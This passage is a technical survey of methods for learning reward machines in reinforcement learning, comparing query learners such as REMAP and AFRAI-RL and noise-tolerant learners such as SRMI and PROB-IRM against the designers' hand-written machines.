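Wu and colleagues compared the running times of their method, Hyde and Santos's method, and a 2023 method by Abate and colleagues on tasks with three to five phases. The 2023 method uses hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of processes whose states can't be observed directly.

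| Grid | Phases | Traces | Wu and colleagues (s) | Hyde and Santos (s) | Hidden Markov models (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 275 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 104 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 500 | 3.9 | about 5,500 | over 6,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 6,000 | 56.1 | timed out | timed out |

The speed advantage is large from the 4 × 4 grid onwards, but the comparison measured only time. Wu and colleagues state that their method inferred the correct automaton on the 5 × 5 grid. They do not report the size of the learned automaton for any of the three grids, or the rate of correct results over repeated runs.

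A larger test, on a random 25 × 25 grid generated from a seven-state transition machine and a three-state reward machine, does allow a comparison of sizes. The full method learned a seven-state transition machine and a two-state reward machine from 1,000 traces and again from 10,000, although the running text gives three states for the reward machine in the larger data set. A Q-learning agent using the seven-state and two-state machines converged to the optimal policy.

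The missing third state may be harmless. The designer's reward machine includes a terminal state, which a learner can merge with another state, as in the coffee task. The reward learner also receives the state of the transition machine as an input, which can replace some of its own memory. Only a comparison of the two machines' outputs could show whether either explanation is right or whether the learned machine gets some rewards wrong.

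When Wu and colleagues withheld that input, the learned reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and to 218 with 1,000. A machine that runs the two original machines side by side needs at most 7 × 3 = 21 states and reproduces every reward, so the machine with 218 states was far from minimal.

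## Learners that may ask a teacher questions: measured recovery in OfficeWorld and CraftWorld

Most of the learners described so far learn only from sequences the agent happens to produce, so an error can remain until the agent produces a sequence that exposes it. A query learner chooses its own sequences and asks a teacher about them. If the teacher can answer for any sequence, even one that no agent could produce on the map, the answers also determine the edges that the agent's experience cannot. Full equivalence is then a realistic goal, and one group has measured how often its learner reaches it.

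### Membership and equivalence queries

Most query learners are based on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata that accept or reject sequences. L* uses two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner names a sequence and the teacher says whether the target automaton accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher confirms it or returns a counterexample.

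The learner stores the answers in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a prefix, each column to a suffix, and each entry holds the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. If two rows differ, some suffix separates the two prefixes, so they must lead to different states. If two rows are equal, L* treats the prefixes as the same state for the time being. The table lists a set of main prefixes, which supply the states, and every extension of them by one label, which supplies the edges. It must meet two conditions before L* can read an automaton from it:

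- The table is *closed* if each extension has the same row as some main prefix. If one does not, an edge leads to a state that is still missing, and L* makes the extension a main prefix.
- The table is *consistent* if main prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after any further label. If they do not, L* adds a suffix that tells them apart.

### REMAP on a task with two labels

For reward machines, the obvious membership query is "what reward does this sequence earn?" Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) argued in the first version of their paper, *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*, that people find it easier to compare two options than to give exact numbers. Their algorithm, REMAP (reward machine acquisition from preferences), therefore asks only which of two sequences the teacher prefers, or whether they tie. The teacher prefers the sequence whose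 last step gives the higher reward, regardless of rewards from earlier steps.

REMAP fills its table with variables instead of rewards. A tie merges two variables into one, and a strict preference adds an inequality between them. The finite set of possible rewards, such as 0 and 1, is known, so a constraint solver can pick values from it that satisfy every inequality. With each counterexample, the teacher also gives the correct reward for that sequence.

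In the paper's example, *a* is the empty label and *b* is a label with one event. The reward is 1 when *b* first occurs and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | REMAP compares the empty sequence, *a* and *b* | the empty sequence and *a* tie and share a variable x; *b* beats both and gets y, with x < y |
| 2 | no main prefix has the row of *b*, so REMAP adds *b* and asks about *ba* and *bb* | both tie with x, and the table is closed |
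| 3 | the solver sets x = 0 and y = 1 | a two-state machine that returns to the start after *b* |
| 4 | the teacher rejects it with the counterexample *bab* | the machine gives 1, but the correct reward is 0 |
| 5 | REMAP adds *ba* and *bab* as main prefixes | the empty sequence and *ba* have equal rows, but a further *b* earns y after one and x after the other |
| 6 | REMAP adds the suffix *b* | three different rows, so three states, and the teacher confirms the machine |

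The first machine missed a stage. It did not distinguish "the event has not happened yet" from "the task is over", because the reward is 0 in both. The added suffix separates them, since the next *b* earns a reward only if the event has not happened yet.

REMAP learns a Moore machine, in which the reward depends on the state entered rather than the transition. In the example, no further reward is possible from the second or third state, so a reward machine can merge them and have only two states. Converting the smallest Moore machine can therefore produce a reward machine with more states than it needs.

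### What the teacher's answers guarantee

Under exact equivalence queries, REMAP always ends with the smallest Moore machine that gives the correct reward for every possible sequence. The proof by Hsiung and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Each proposed machine is as small as the answers so far allow, so it never has more states than the smallest correct machine.
2. Each counterexample either fixes the value of one more variable or forces the next machine to have more states.
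3. Both numbers have an upper limit. With n states and r possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries. For the coffee task, which needs four Moore states and two rewards, that is five.
4. REMAP stops only when the teacher finds no counterexample, so the last machine is correct.

The environment plays no part in this argument, so REMAP's guarantee, unlike JIRP's, covers all sequences and not only the attainable ones.

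An exact equivalence query requires a teacher who can compare two whole machines. A less capable teacher can draw random sequences and confirm the proposal if it gets all of them right. Hsiung and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. Choose an error rate ε and a failure probability d, and let the teacher draw at least

mₖ = (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences for the k-th equivalence query, rounded up. With a probability of at least 1 − d, the final machine then gives the wrong reward on at most a share ε of sequences drawn in the same way. A machine with a higher error rate passes m independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. The formula keeps this below d/2^k, and these limits add up to at most d over all queries. For an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the teacher needs 369 sequences for the first query and 647 for the fifth.

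This second guarantee is weak for the sequences an agent meets. In the experiments, a random sequence has five labels on average, and each label is equally likely to be any set of events. If a task uses all eight office events, only 9 of the 256 possible labels occur on the standard map, so fewer than one in 18 million five-label sequences contain only those labels. Even with just the three events of the coffee task, only one in 32 does. A machine can therefore meet the error limit and still be wrong on many of the sequences an agent can produce. The search for the smallest machine makes this unlikely in practice, but the theorem does not rule it out.

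### Repairing the designers' machines

A teacher must have exactly one answer for every sequence. The machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues published for OfficeWorld and CraftWorld do not always meet this requirement, so Hsiung and colleagues had to repair them before using them as the standard of comparison.

In the published machines, some pairs of state and label have no edge, and by convention every missing edge leads to a single terminal state. A designer can use this convention to end an episode when the agent breaks a decoration, without drawing an edge for it. But an edge may also be missing because the designer never thought about that label. Hsiung and colleagues added the missing edges according to the convention, so a learner has to reproduce the designer's oversights as well as decisions.

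Craft tasks 5 to 10, the six that leave some freedom in the order of events, have a second problem. Their machines have a state with one outgoing edge for event *a* (such as iron) and another for event *b* (such as wood), so a label containing both events satisfies both edges.

The group repaired this by adding a state, q5, for when both events occur at once. From q5, another occurrence of either event leads to q4, and any other label leaves the machine in q5. If q4 is the state for "both collected", as the pattern suggests, an agent that picks up iron and wood in a single step must then find one of them again before it can continue. The English description of the task suggests a simpler repair, in which the double label leads straight to q4 without a new state. The two repairs are different machines, although they give the same rewards on any map with at most one event per cell.

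The choice of repair affects any comparison between learners. On a map with one event per cell, no agent can reach q5. Even with unlimited experience, an exact version of JIRP would have no evidence for q5 and would leave it out, because it learns a minimal machine. It would then score 0% for same structure on all six tasks, while REMAP could score 100%, even though both would have learned everything their evidence contained.

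Some of the repaired machines also have more states than they need, because Hsiung and colleagues left equivalent terminal states unmerged. REMAP always returns a minimal machine, so it cannot reproduce these duplicates. From answers alone, a learner can recover only the reward for every sequence, and therefore the smallest complete and deterministic machine that produces those rewards. Unless the designer's machine already has that form, a recovery rate refers to this smallest machine rather than the one the designer wrote.

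### How often REMAP recovered the machine

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four office tasks and ten craft tasks, with 100 runs for each machine. Judging by the task descriptions, the 14 tasks contain nine different machines, because some tasks differ only in the names of their events.

With exact equivalence queries, REMAP returned a correct machine in every run. This is the most direct answer available to the question of how often a learner of minimal machines recovers the designer's machine, and the answer is always. The theorem already implies this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as intended. It also holds under generous conditions:

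- The teacher has the repaired machine and runs it on any sequence the learner names, whether or not an agent could produce it.
- The answers contain no errors, and each counterexample comes with its correct reward.
- The learner knows all the labels and possible rewards in advance.

With random sampling, the share of correct machines depends on how many sequences the teacher tests per equivalence query (settings included 25, 100 and 500). Hsiung and colleagues plot this share for each task and report that it rises to 1 on all 14 tasks as the number of samples grows. They do not list the shares at individual settings in the text.

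A calculation for three of the tasks shows why small samples fail. REMAP's first table contains only the empty sequence and single labels, none of which earns a reward. If the solver gives their shared variable the value 0, the first proposal is a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The teacher compares only the last reward of each sequence, so it detects the error only if a random sequence ends on the rewarded step. The figures below are derived from the sampling rule and the task definitions, not from the paper's results, and assume that the teacher tests only random sequences.

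| Task | Random sequences that expose the error | Chance that 25 samples all miss it | Chance that 500 samples all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plank | 1 in 9 | 5% | practically zero |
| coffee | 1 in 64 | 67% | 0.04% |
| patrol A, B, C, D | 1 in 1,024 | 98% | 61% |

The office tasks are harder to test with random sequences because half of all random labels contain a decoration, which ends the task. In the patrol task, a teacher that tests 25 samples would usually accept a machine that misses every stage. With 5,000 samples, the chance of accepting it falls below 1%. The teacher could catch the error much sooner by also testing sequences that follow the edges of the designer's machine.

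Hsiung and colleagues include such sequences in the final test set, and a learned machine counts as correct only if it makes no errors on that set. The set contains about 36,000 sequences for each office task and each of the first four craft tasks, and between 1.4 million and 24.6 million for the other craft tasks. For machines this small, a test of that size probably misses very few errors. An exact check would also have taken little computation, because a program can run the learned machine and the designer's side by side and visit every pair of states they can reach together.

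They also measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses by learning its policy from the learned machine instead of the designer's. They trained at least ten agents with each learned machine, for 200,000 steps in OfficeWorld or two million in CraftWorld, and averaged the reward per step over the second half of training. Average regret fell to zero on every task as the number of samples grew.

This average covers all 100 learned machines for a task, including the correct ones, so it understates the loss from a wrong machine. For example, if 90 machines are correct and have zero regret, an average regret of 0.01 means that the other ten have an average regret of 0.1.

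### The number of questions

The teacher in these experiments is a program, and a person could hardly replace it. With eight events, the first table has 257 rows, one for the empty sequence and one for each label. In the first version of REMAP, the teacher compared every pair of sequences in the table, or about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 sequences. The later version, which Hsiung and colleagues presented at the verification conference CAV in 2025, sorts the sequences instead. In runs with exact equivalence queries, it made about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons for N sequences, or about 19,500 for 10,000. L* would need 10,000 membership queries, but each answer would have to be an exact reward.

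A human teacher would also sometimes contradict themselves, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work. Their follow-up, *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), moves from preferences to other kinds of constraint on the outputs. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, lets the source of the preferences change as queries accumulate, but it learns policies for games rather than reward machines.

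### When the agent has to be the teacher

If no teacher has the designer's machine, the agent has to answer the queries by acting. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, took this approach when they combined L* with standard reinforcement learning. To answer a membership query, the agent tries to produce the sequence and checks whether it earns the reward. For an equivalence query, it searches its stored traces for a counterexample and, if it finds none, keeps learning with the current automaton until one appears.

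*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar method, AFRAI-RL. To answer a membership query, the agent follows a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next label in the queried sequence appears. It keeps a separate set of action values for these queries, so searching for answers does not change what it has learned about the task.

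Some queried sequences are impossible in the environment, and the agent cannot know this. AFRAI-RL records a "no" if the agent has not produced the sequence after a fixed number of episodes, which was 500 in the experiments. It corrects the entry if the agent later produces the sequence. Gaon and Brafman also record a negative answer after a fixed number of attempts.

These default answers can add states that the designer's machine does not have. On the standard office map, no coffee cell is next to the office, so the agent can never produce the label sequence "coffee, office". The learner therefore records a "no" for it, although the designer's machine would reward it, and a "yes" for "coffee, empty, empty, office", which the agent can produce. The table now distinguishes an agent that has just picked up coffee from one that picked it up two steps ago, so the automaton needs an extra state.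 No later episode can correct the false "no". As in DeepSynth, the automaton encodes limits on the agent's movement as if they were part of the task.

The extra states need not cause wrong rewards on the original map. Xu and colleagues prove that AFRAI-RL eventually learns an automaton that is equivalent to the designer's on attainable sequences, if episodes are at least as long as JIRP's theorem requires. But their proof also assumes that the agent answers every membership query correctly, which it cannot do for impossible sequences. The claim that the learned automaton is the smallest therefore does not follow. Gaon and Brafman prove only that the policy becomes optimal in the limit, and they assume that the agent has a positive chance of producing every queried sequence.

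*Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) reports that the automata learners Gaon and Brafman used are sensitive to noise and often return large automata that vary with the sample, even for simple rewards. Default answers may be part of the reason. Gaon and Brafman's automata also read the agent's full history of states and actions instead of a few named events, which gives the learner many more symbols. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) apply L* to an agent that knows how its environment works and lacks only the reward machine, so it could work out which sequences are impossible instead of guessing after a failed search.

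Xu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL on three office tasks and two Minecraft-style tasks, with ten runs each. In the table, "states needed" is the number of states, including the final one, in the smallest machine that fits the task description. The last two columns give the average number of training steps before the policy became optimal.

| Task | Events in order | States needed | AFRAI-RL | JIRP with a SAT solver |
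|---|---|---|---|---|
| office 1 | a, b, a, c | 5 | 200,000 | not within 1 million |
| office 2 | b, c, a, b, c, a | 7 | 1.8 million | not within 2 million |
| office 3 | c, b, a, b, c, a | 7 | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| hammer | string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 6 | 190,000 | not within 400,000 |
| spear | string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 6 | 170,000 | not within 250,000 |

Neither LRM nor PPO2, a neural-network method that received the agent's past states, reached an optimal policy on any of the five tasks. Xu and colleagues write that AFRAI-RL converges at worst "88.8% faster" than the baselines, but taking 4.0 million steps instead of 4.5 million is a reduction of only about 11%.

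Every task in the table repeats at least one event, so the agent must remember its progress. Its success is therefore good evidence that the learned automata were sufficient for the policy. The case studies compare only reward curves, so they don't show whether the default answers added states to the automata.

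## Noisy rewards and noisy event detectors

The size limit on exact minimal learners holds only if the designer's machine fits every trace. If rewards vary at random or a detector misreports events, the designer's machine can contradict some traces, and a learner that must fit them all will then reject it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, uses a Minecraft-inspired grid called Mining. The agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and carry it to a marketplace without stepping into a trap. The true machine has five states: nothing found, equipment found, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and finished. In the noise-free version, gold sells for 1 and platinum for 1.1. In the noisy version, each price varies with the purity of the ore and the state of the market.

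Suppose the agent takes the same route twice and receives 1.07 for its platinum the first time and 1.12 the second. The two label sequences are identical, so no ordinary reward machine of any size fits both traces, and a learner that keeps adding states until a machine fits will never stop.

If the second trip takes one step longer, a machine can still fit both trips, but it has to count steps to distinguish them. In any one state, a machine gives a single fixed reward for reaching the marketplace. A hundred deliveries with a hundred different rewards therefore need at least a hundred states, although five are enough for the task.

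### Machines that pay a distribution

Corazza and colleagues replace the fixed reward on each edge with a probability distribution over a bounded interval, and call the result a stochastic reward machine. Their learner, SRMI (stochastic reward machine inference), must be given the noise bound ε, which is half the width of the widest interval. A trace fits a machine if every observed reward lies within ε of the mean on the corresponding edge. SRMI uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that fits all stored counterexamples.

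With symmetric noise, no reward lies further than ε from its true mean, so the true machine again fits every trace and the size limit holds. But if the user sets ε too low, the learned machine can grow as before, and if ε is too high, the learner can treat the differences between stages as noise and merge them.

SRMI distinguishes two types of counterexample. Suppose ε is 0.1, the current machine has one state for carrying either ore, and its mean price is 1.0. All prices so far have been between 0.95 and 1.08.

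- *Type 1:* A delivery pays 1.13, which is too far from 1.0. A mean of 1.04 is within 0.1 of every price seen so far, so SRMI shifts the mean and keeps the states and edges.
- *Type 2:* A later delivery pays 0.91. The prices now span 0.22, and no single mean can be within 0.1 of all of them. SRMI has to look for a machine with a different structure, which may separate gold from platinum.

Until the second delivery, no trace could show that the smallest machine was missing a stage. If gold prices are uniform between 0.9 and 1.1 and platinum prices between 1.0 and 1.2, a random gold price and a random platinum price are far enough apart to distinguish only one time in eight. Noise therefore delays the discovery of stages with similar rewards.

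The solver's means can also be very inaccurate. Corazza and colleagues give an example in which one event gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 100, so ε is 45. Any mean from −44 to 45 then fits the first event. After each update, SRMI therefore re-estimates the means from all recorded traces that fit the machine. It uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest reward on each edge, because an ordinary average could be more than ε from an observed reward. For asymmetric noise, SRMI learns the policy using a second copy of the machine with ordinary averages.

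### Equivalence in expectation

Two stochastic machines are *equivalent in expectation* if, for every label sequence, they give the same expected reward at every step, even if their reward distributions differ. Corazza and colleagues prove that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy, because the agent maximises expected reward, which does not depend on the spread of the distribution.

They also prove that SRMI converges to a machine equivalent in expectation to the true one. The machine's structure eventually stops changing, by the same argument as for JIRP, and the means then converge as the agent collects more rewards. Equivalence in expectation is defined over all label sequences, but the agent can sample only attainable ones, so the proof supports equivalence in expectation only on attainable sequences.

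The theorem requires any two reward distributions that fit into one interval of width 2ε to have the same mean. Rewards uniform between 0.1 and 0.2 and rewards uniform between 0 and 1 break this rule. Both fit into an interval of width 1, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5. SRMI could merge the two stages permanently, since no reward would be inconsistent with the merged machine.

### What the Mining runs tested

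Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a baseline that replays each counterexample several times and averages the rewards before running JIRP's exact inference. They ran each method ten times on each task.

In Mining, SRMI reached an optimal policy faster than the baseline, which replayed each counterexample 20 times. JIRP timed out while inferring larger and larger machines, as the argument about prices predicts. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

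The second task, Harvest, rewards the agent for planting, watering, harvesting and selling in that order. Every transition is its own label, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice. The baseline stalled while collecting five samples per counterexample, JIRP timed out again, and SRMI learned the optimal policy.

The paper shows the true Mining machine but no learned one, and it gives no state counts, so the experiments test only whether the machines were sufficient for the policy. That is a weak test of whether a machine distinguishes gold from platinum, because one that merged them would still lead the agent to equipment, ore and market in the right order, and either ore sells for about 1. The reward curves could therefore hardly show whether SRMI had found all five states or missed one.

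### Beliefs about where events are

Wrong labels cause a different problem. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) studies an agent that does not know which cells contain coffee, offices or obstacles. The agent keeps a probability for each event in each cell and updates these probabilities after each sensor reading.

Let q₁ be the probability that the sensor reports an event that is present, and q₀ the probability that it reports one that is absent. In terms of odds (the probability that the event is present divided by the probability that it is absent), Bayes' rule is simple:

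- A positive reading multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀.
- A negative reading multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

For example, suppose q₁ = 0.8, q₀ = 0.3 and the starting odds are even. If a cell contains coffee, ten readings will typically include eight positives and two negatives. In any order, these readings raise the odds that the cell contains coffee to about 209 to 1, a probability of 99.5%.

Verginis and colleagues present plots for 500 random sensors in each of four cases as evidence of convergence to the truth. Convergence happens because the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth, on average, whenever q₁ and q₀ differ. If they are equal, the sensor is useless. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided the agent knows that it is always wrong.

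The agent treats an event as present in a cell if its probability is at least 0.5, and passes the resulting labels to JIRP. After each episode, it compares its latest beliefs with those used to produce the current labels. If they differ by more than a small threshold, it adopts the latest beliefs and discards the machine, the counterexamples and the action values, which all depend on the old labels.

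### One wrong label can rule out every machine

An example adapted from Verginis and colleagues shows why the agent has to start again. The grid has two rows of five cells. The top row has coffee in its second cell, and the bottom row has obstacles in its second and third cells and the office in its fourth. The agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. Its sensors have wrongly placed another obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row.

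| Route after the coffee | Labels the agent records | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, down | empty, obstacle, office | 1 |
| right, down, right | empty, obstacle, office | 0 |

No machine can give two different rewards for the same labels, so a single false obstacle makes exact inference impossible. Other errors do not prevent it. If the task accepts either coffee or water and the sensors mistake the water for coffee, some machine still fits every trace. That machine need not mention water, so it can give the correct rewards on this map with the wrong labels and still differ from the designer's machine.

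When no machine fits, the search would keep trying larger machines, so Verginis and colleagues limit the number of states and go back to the last machine the learner inferred. They prove that the policy becomes optimal if the labels become entirely correct after finitely many episodes and the episodes are as long as JIRP's theorem requires. They assume that the labels become correct and do not derive this from the sensors.

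### "Successful inference" on house floor plans

The paper reports one figure that looks like a recovery rate. The group tested the algorithm on floor plans of real houses, where the task was to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. They trained five agents on each of 75 plans and report that the agents successfully inferred the reward machine on all 75 with each of four sensor models, compared with 63 for agents that never updated their random initial beliefs.

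The paper does not define success, but judging by the second figure, the count seems to record whether inference finished, not whether the learned machine matched the designer's. The group had removed exactly 12 plans because inference on them took unreasonably long, which leaves 63. A limit of four states also ruled out large errors, since three are enough for this task.

On a harder task with seven floor plans, agents without belief updates failed to infer any machine. The task was to reach the kitchen while avoiding the bathroom, then reach the bathroom while avoiding the bedroom.

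### Stairs in the craft world

The most complex task in the paper is building stairs in a craft world of 12 by 9 cells, which takes five steps: wood, toolshed, workbench, iron and factory. Some mistakes reset the task, such as using the workbench before the toolshed or the factory before collecting iron. A machine for this task needs six states, including the final one. That is close to the practical limit, because inference took unreasonably long for machines with more than seven.

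Verginis and colleagues ran ten agents with each of four sensor models, in episodes of up to 400 steps. The table shows how often the agents replaced their labels on average, and how many training steps it took for half and for three quarters of the runs to solve the task.

| Sensor model | Label updates | Half of runs | Three quarters of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 1 | 1.44 million | 1.94 million |
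| always wrong | 1 | 1.24 million | 1.91 million |
| random probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.53 million | 1.95 million |
| random probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.8 | 1.83 million | 1.99 million |

The labels settled within a few episodes, so most of the training time went into learning the machine and the policy. Training stopped at two million steps, and the table does not show whether the remaining quarter of the runs ever solved the task. The sensors also followed the probabilities the agent assumed, a favourable condition.

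The paper shows the hand-written stairs machine but not the machines the agents inferred. We can't tell from the rewards alone whether the learned machines included the resets. The agents chose 30% of their actions at random, so some agents probably ran into a reset and produced a counterexample. But a machine without resets would be enough for an agent that already knows the correct route.

Success here is good evidence for the loosest grade, because an agent can hardly complete five ordered steps without tracking its progress. The failures of ordinary Q-learning and a deep Q-network add less evidence than they seem to, because both used random labels that they never corrected, and so lacked accurate labels as well as a machine.

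### PROB-IRM and the price of ignoring a trace

Averaging sensor readings for each cell works only if events stay in the same cells. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, wanted a method that also works when the map changes between episodes. Their algorithm, PROB-IRM (probabilistic induction of reward machines), leaves the labels uncertain and allows the learned machine to contradict some traces. Parać and colleagues published an extended version in October 2026.

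Even a good sensor can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. In an example from the 2026 paper, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only about 65%, because false alarms from the 106 cells without coffee are a little more than half as common as correct detections.

PROB-IRM turns each uncertain trace into several definite ones by sampling which events occurred at each step from these probabilities. The 2026 version draws ten samples per trace, then merges identical samples and adds their weights, so sequences sampled more often count for more. The agent still observes without noise whether each episode succeeded, failed or did neither.

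ILASP, the logic-programming system in ISA, then searches for the machine with the lowest score:

score = total length of the rules + total penalty of the traces the machine gets wrong.

In noise-free ISA, the penalty for getting any trace wrong is infinite, so the machine must fit them all. With finite penalties, the learner can incur a smaller penalty by getting a rare trace wrong than by adding an edge for it.

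Parac and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong even with perfect sensors. The agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. Each edge adds 6 to the learner's objective, and the trace penalties total 10. After one success at A and two at B, the penalties are about 3 for the A trace and 7 for the B trace.

| Machine accepts | Rule length | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 10 | 10 |
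| A only | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| B only | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| A and B (correct) | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The learner chooses the machine that accepts only B. The correct machine always scores 12 and the empty machine scores at most 10, so with these settings the learner can never choose the correct machine, however many traces the agent collects.

Parac and colleagues show that the learner can alternate forever between "A only" and "B only" as the proportions shift. Each switch takes more traces than the last, and by the thousandth machine a switch takes about 10⁸⁷ traces. They consider endless switching unlikely in practice, but in this example an agent that stops switching still has a wrong machine.

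### Choosing the penalties

The total penalty determines how much evidence the learner needs to add an edge. In a test on the coffee and mail task, an edge added 2 to the score the learner minimizes and each condition on it added 1, so an edge with three conditions added 5. With a total penalty of 100, such an edge is worth adding only if it corrects traces that carry at least 5% of the total. With the default of 3,200, 0.16% is enough. Totals of 100 and 200 produced machines so compact that agents could not solve the task reliably. Higher totals gave better but more variable results.

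PROB-IRM uses ILASP to search among all machines with up to ten states. It cannot start small and add states one at a time, because with finite penalties a machine with very few states already counts as a solution. The learned machine has the lowest score but not necessarily the fewest states, so it can be too small if it ignores real traces and too large if it fits false ones.

The weights also have to balance the types of trace. Early in training, failures are much more common than successes. When Parac and colleagues gave every trace the same basic weight in the coffee task, the first learned machine contained only the rule about avoiding decorations, so it lacked the coffee stage and had no way to succeed. They therefore give successes, failures and incomplete traces equal total weight.

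As the agent improves, it stops producing evidence of other routes, as in ISA's gem task, and this causes another imbalance. PROB-IRM therefore adds artificial traces generated from the previous machine, at a quarter of the normal weight. This sped up learning but could preserve the previous machine's mistakes.

### Results against hand-written machines

The agent never knows for certain which machine state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each state and uses these probabilities as its memory. It learns a new machine when they don't match the known outcomes of recent episodes well enough.

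In the 2024 experiments, Parać and colleagues used the coffee task, the coffee and mail task, and the visit to A, B, C and D. The first two had three sets of 10 random maps, and the third had three sets of 50. A detected event was real with a probability of 1, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events of the task were noisy.

Agents with learned machines often matched agents with hand-written ones. The exceptions were the noisiest version of coffee and mail and the two noisiest versions of the visit task. In coffee and mail, many agents replaced their machines shortly before training ended and had little time to learn a new policy. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the method was reliable down to a probability of about 0.75, but runs at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours.

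The 2026 version uses neural networks for the policy. Parac and colleagues tested it at 1, 0.9 and 0.8, on five sets of ten random office maps and in WaterWorld with five random seeds per task. In WaterWorld, a ball-shaped agent has to touch moving coloured balls.

| Task | Learned machines compared with hand-written ones |
|---|---|
| coffee | same final reward at all noise levels, but slower |
| coffee and mail | comparable at all noise levels |
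| visit A, B, C, D | comparable at 1 and 0.9; worse at 0.8 because of one difficult seed |
| red, green, blue | close at all noise levels |
| red before green, blue at any time | same reward and speed |
| red, green, blue, cyan | solved at all noise levels |

ISA solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse with noise, and it did not converge on the noisy visit task. This is good evidence that tolerating some contradictions helps, because ISA treats every false label as true and looks for a machine consistent with it.

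Longer tasks remain difficult. With a probability of 0.8, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. If each required event appears in a sampled trace with a probability of 0.8, all the events appear in 51% of samples for a three-event task and 33% for a five-event task, before counting false alarms, so the learner sees fewer correct examples of success as tasks get longer.

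### A different machine that worked better

Neither paper on PROB-IRM reports a recovery rate for any of the grades. In the 2024 paper, Parać and colleagues describe the learned machines as "potentially imperfect" but show none. Both papers use the hand-written machines as a benchmark for rewards but not for structure, so their results directly support only the loosest grade. For the 2026 experiments, Parać and colleagues published the learned machines from every run as data, so anyone could now compare them with the hand-written ones.

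The learned and hand-written machines can be compared directly on one version of the coffee task, in which the sensors for coffee, office and decorations are all noisy. Agents with the learned machine earned more reward than agents with the hand-written one. The hand-written machine has a transition from the start directly to success, for a cell with both coffee and an office. With noisy sensors, the agent assigns this transition a small probability at every step, and over many steps these probabilities add up until the agent may wrongly conclude that it has finished. With the learned machine, this probability builds up more slowly.

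When labels are exact, a machine with the same structure as the designer's is always sufficient for an optimal policy. This result shows that it can be insufficient when the agent tracks its progress with noisy sensors. The designer's machine still defines the rewards correctly, but the agent can do better using a different machine as its memory.

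## Recovering a machine from behaviour or states alone

Nearly all the learners so far receive rewards, or at least know whether an episode succeeded. In their 2025 work on optimal policies, Shehab and colleagues withhold both. Their learner sees the position, labels and actions of an expert that already has the designer's machine, but never the machine's state. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

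The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often. A strictly optimal expert, by contrast, reveals very little about its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal and is therefore compatible with any behaviour. An expert that varies its actions also eventually produces every attainable label sequence, although some will be very rare.

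### Machines that behaviour cannot separate

Two machines are *policy-equivalent* on a map if their experts choose each action with the same probability in every position after every attainable label sequence. Machines that are equivalent on attainable sequences are always policy-equivalent, but the reverse is not true. A policy-equivalent machine is sufficient for the policy, so policy equivalence falls between the third and fourth grades.

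The main thing behaviour leaves open is the size of the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes π optimal. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T gives their probabilities, and λ is the weight of the bonus for variety. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Since v is arbitrary, a policy leaves one free number per state.

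A reward machine has less freedom, because its rewards depend only on the machine state and the label. But a designer can still choose any number Φ(u) for each machine state and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward on every edge from u to u′. This change is called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) discusses it and several other changes that cannot be detected from particular kinds of data. The table applies potential shaping to the coffee task with γ = 0.9, Φ(u1) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

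| Event | Designer's reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| picking up coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| each further step with coffee | 0 | −0.1 |
| delivering the coffee | 1 | 0 |
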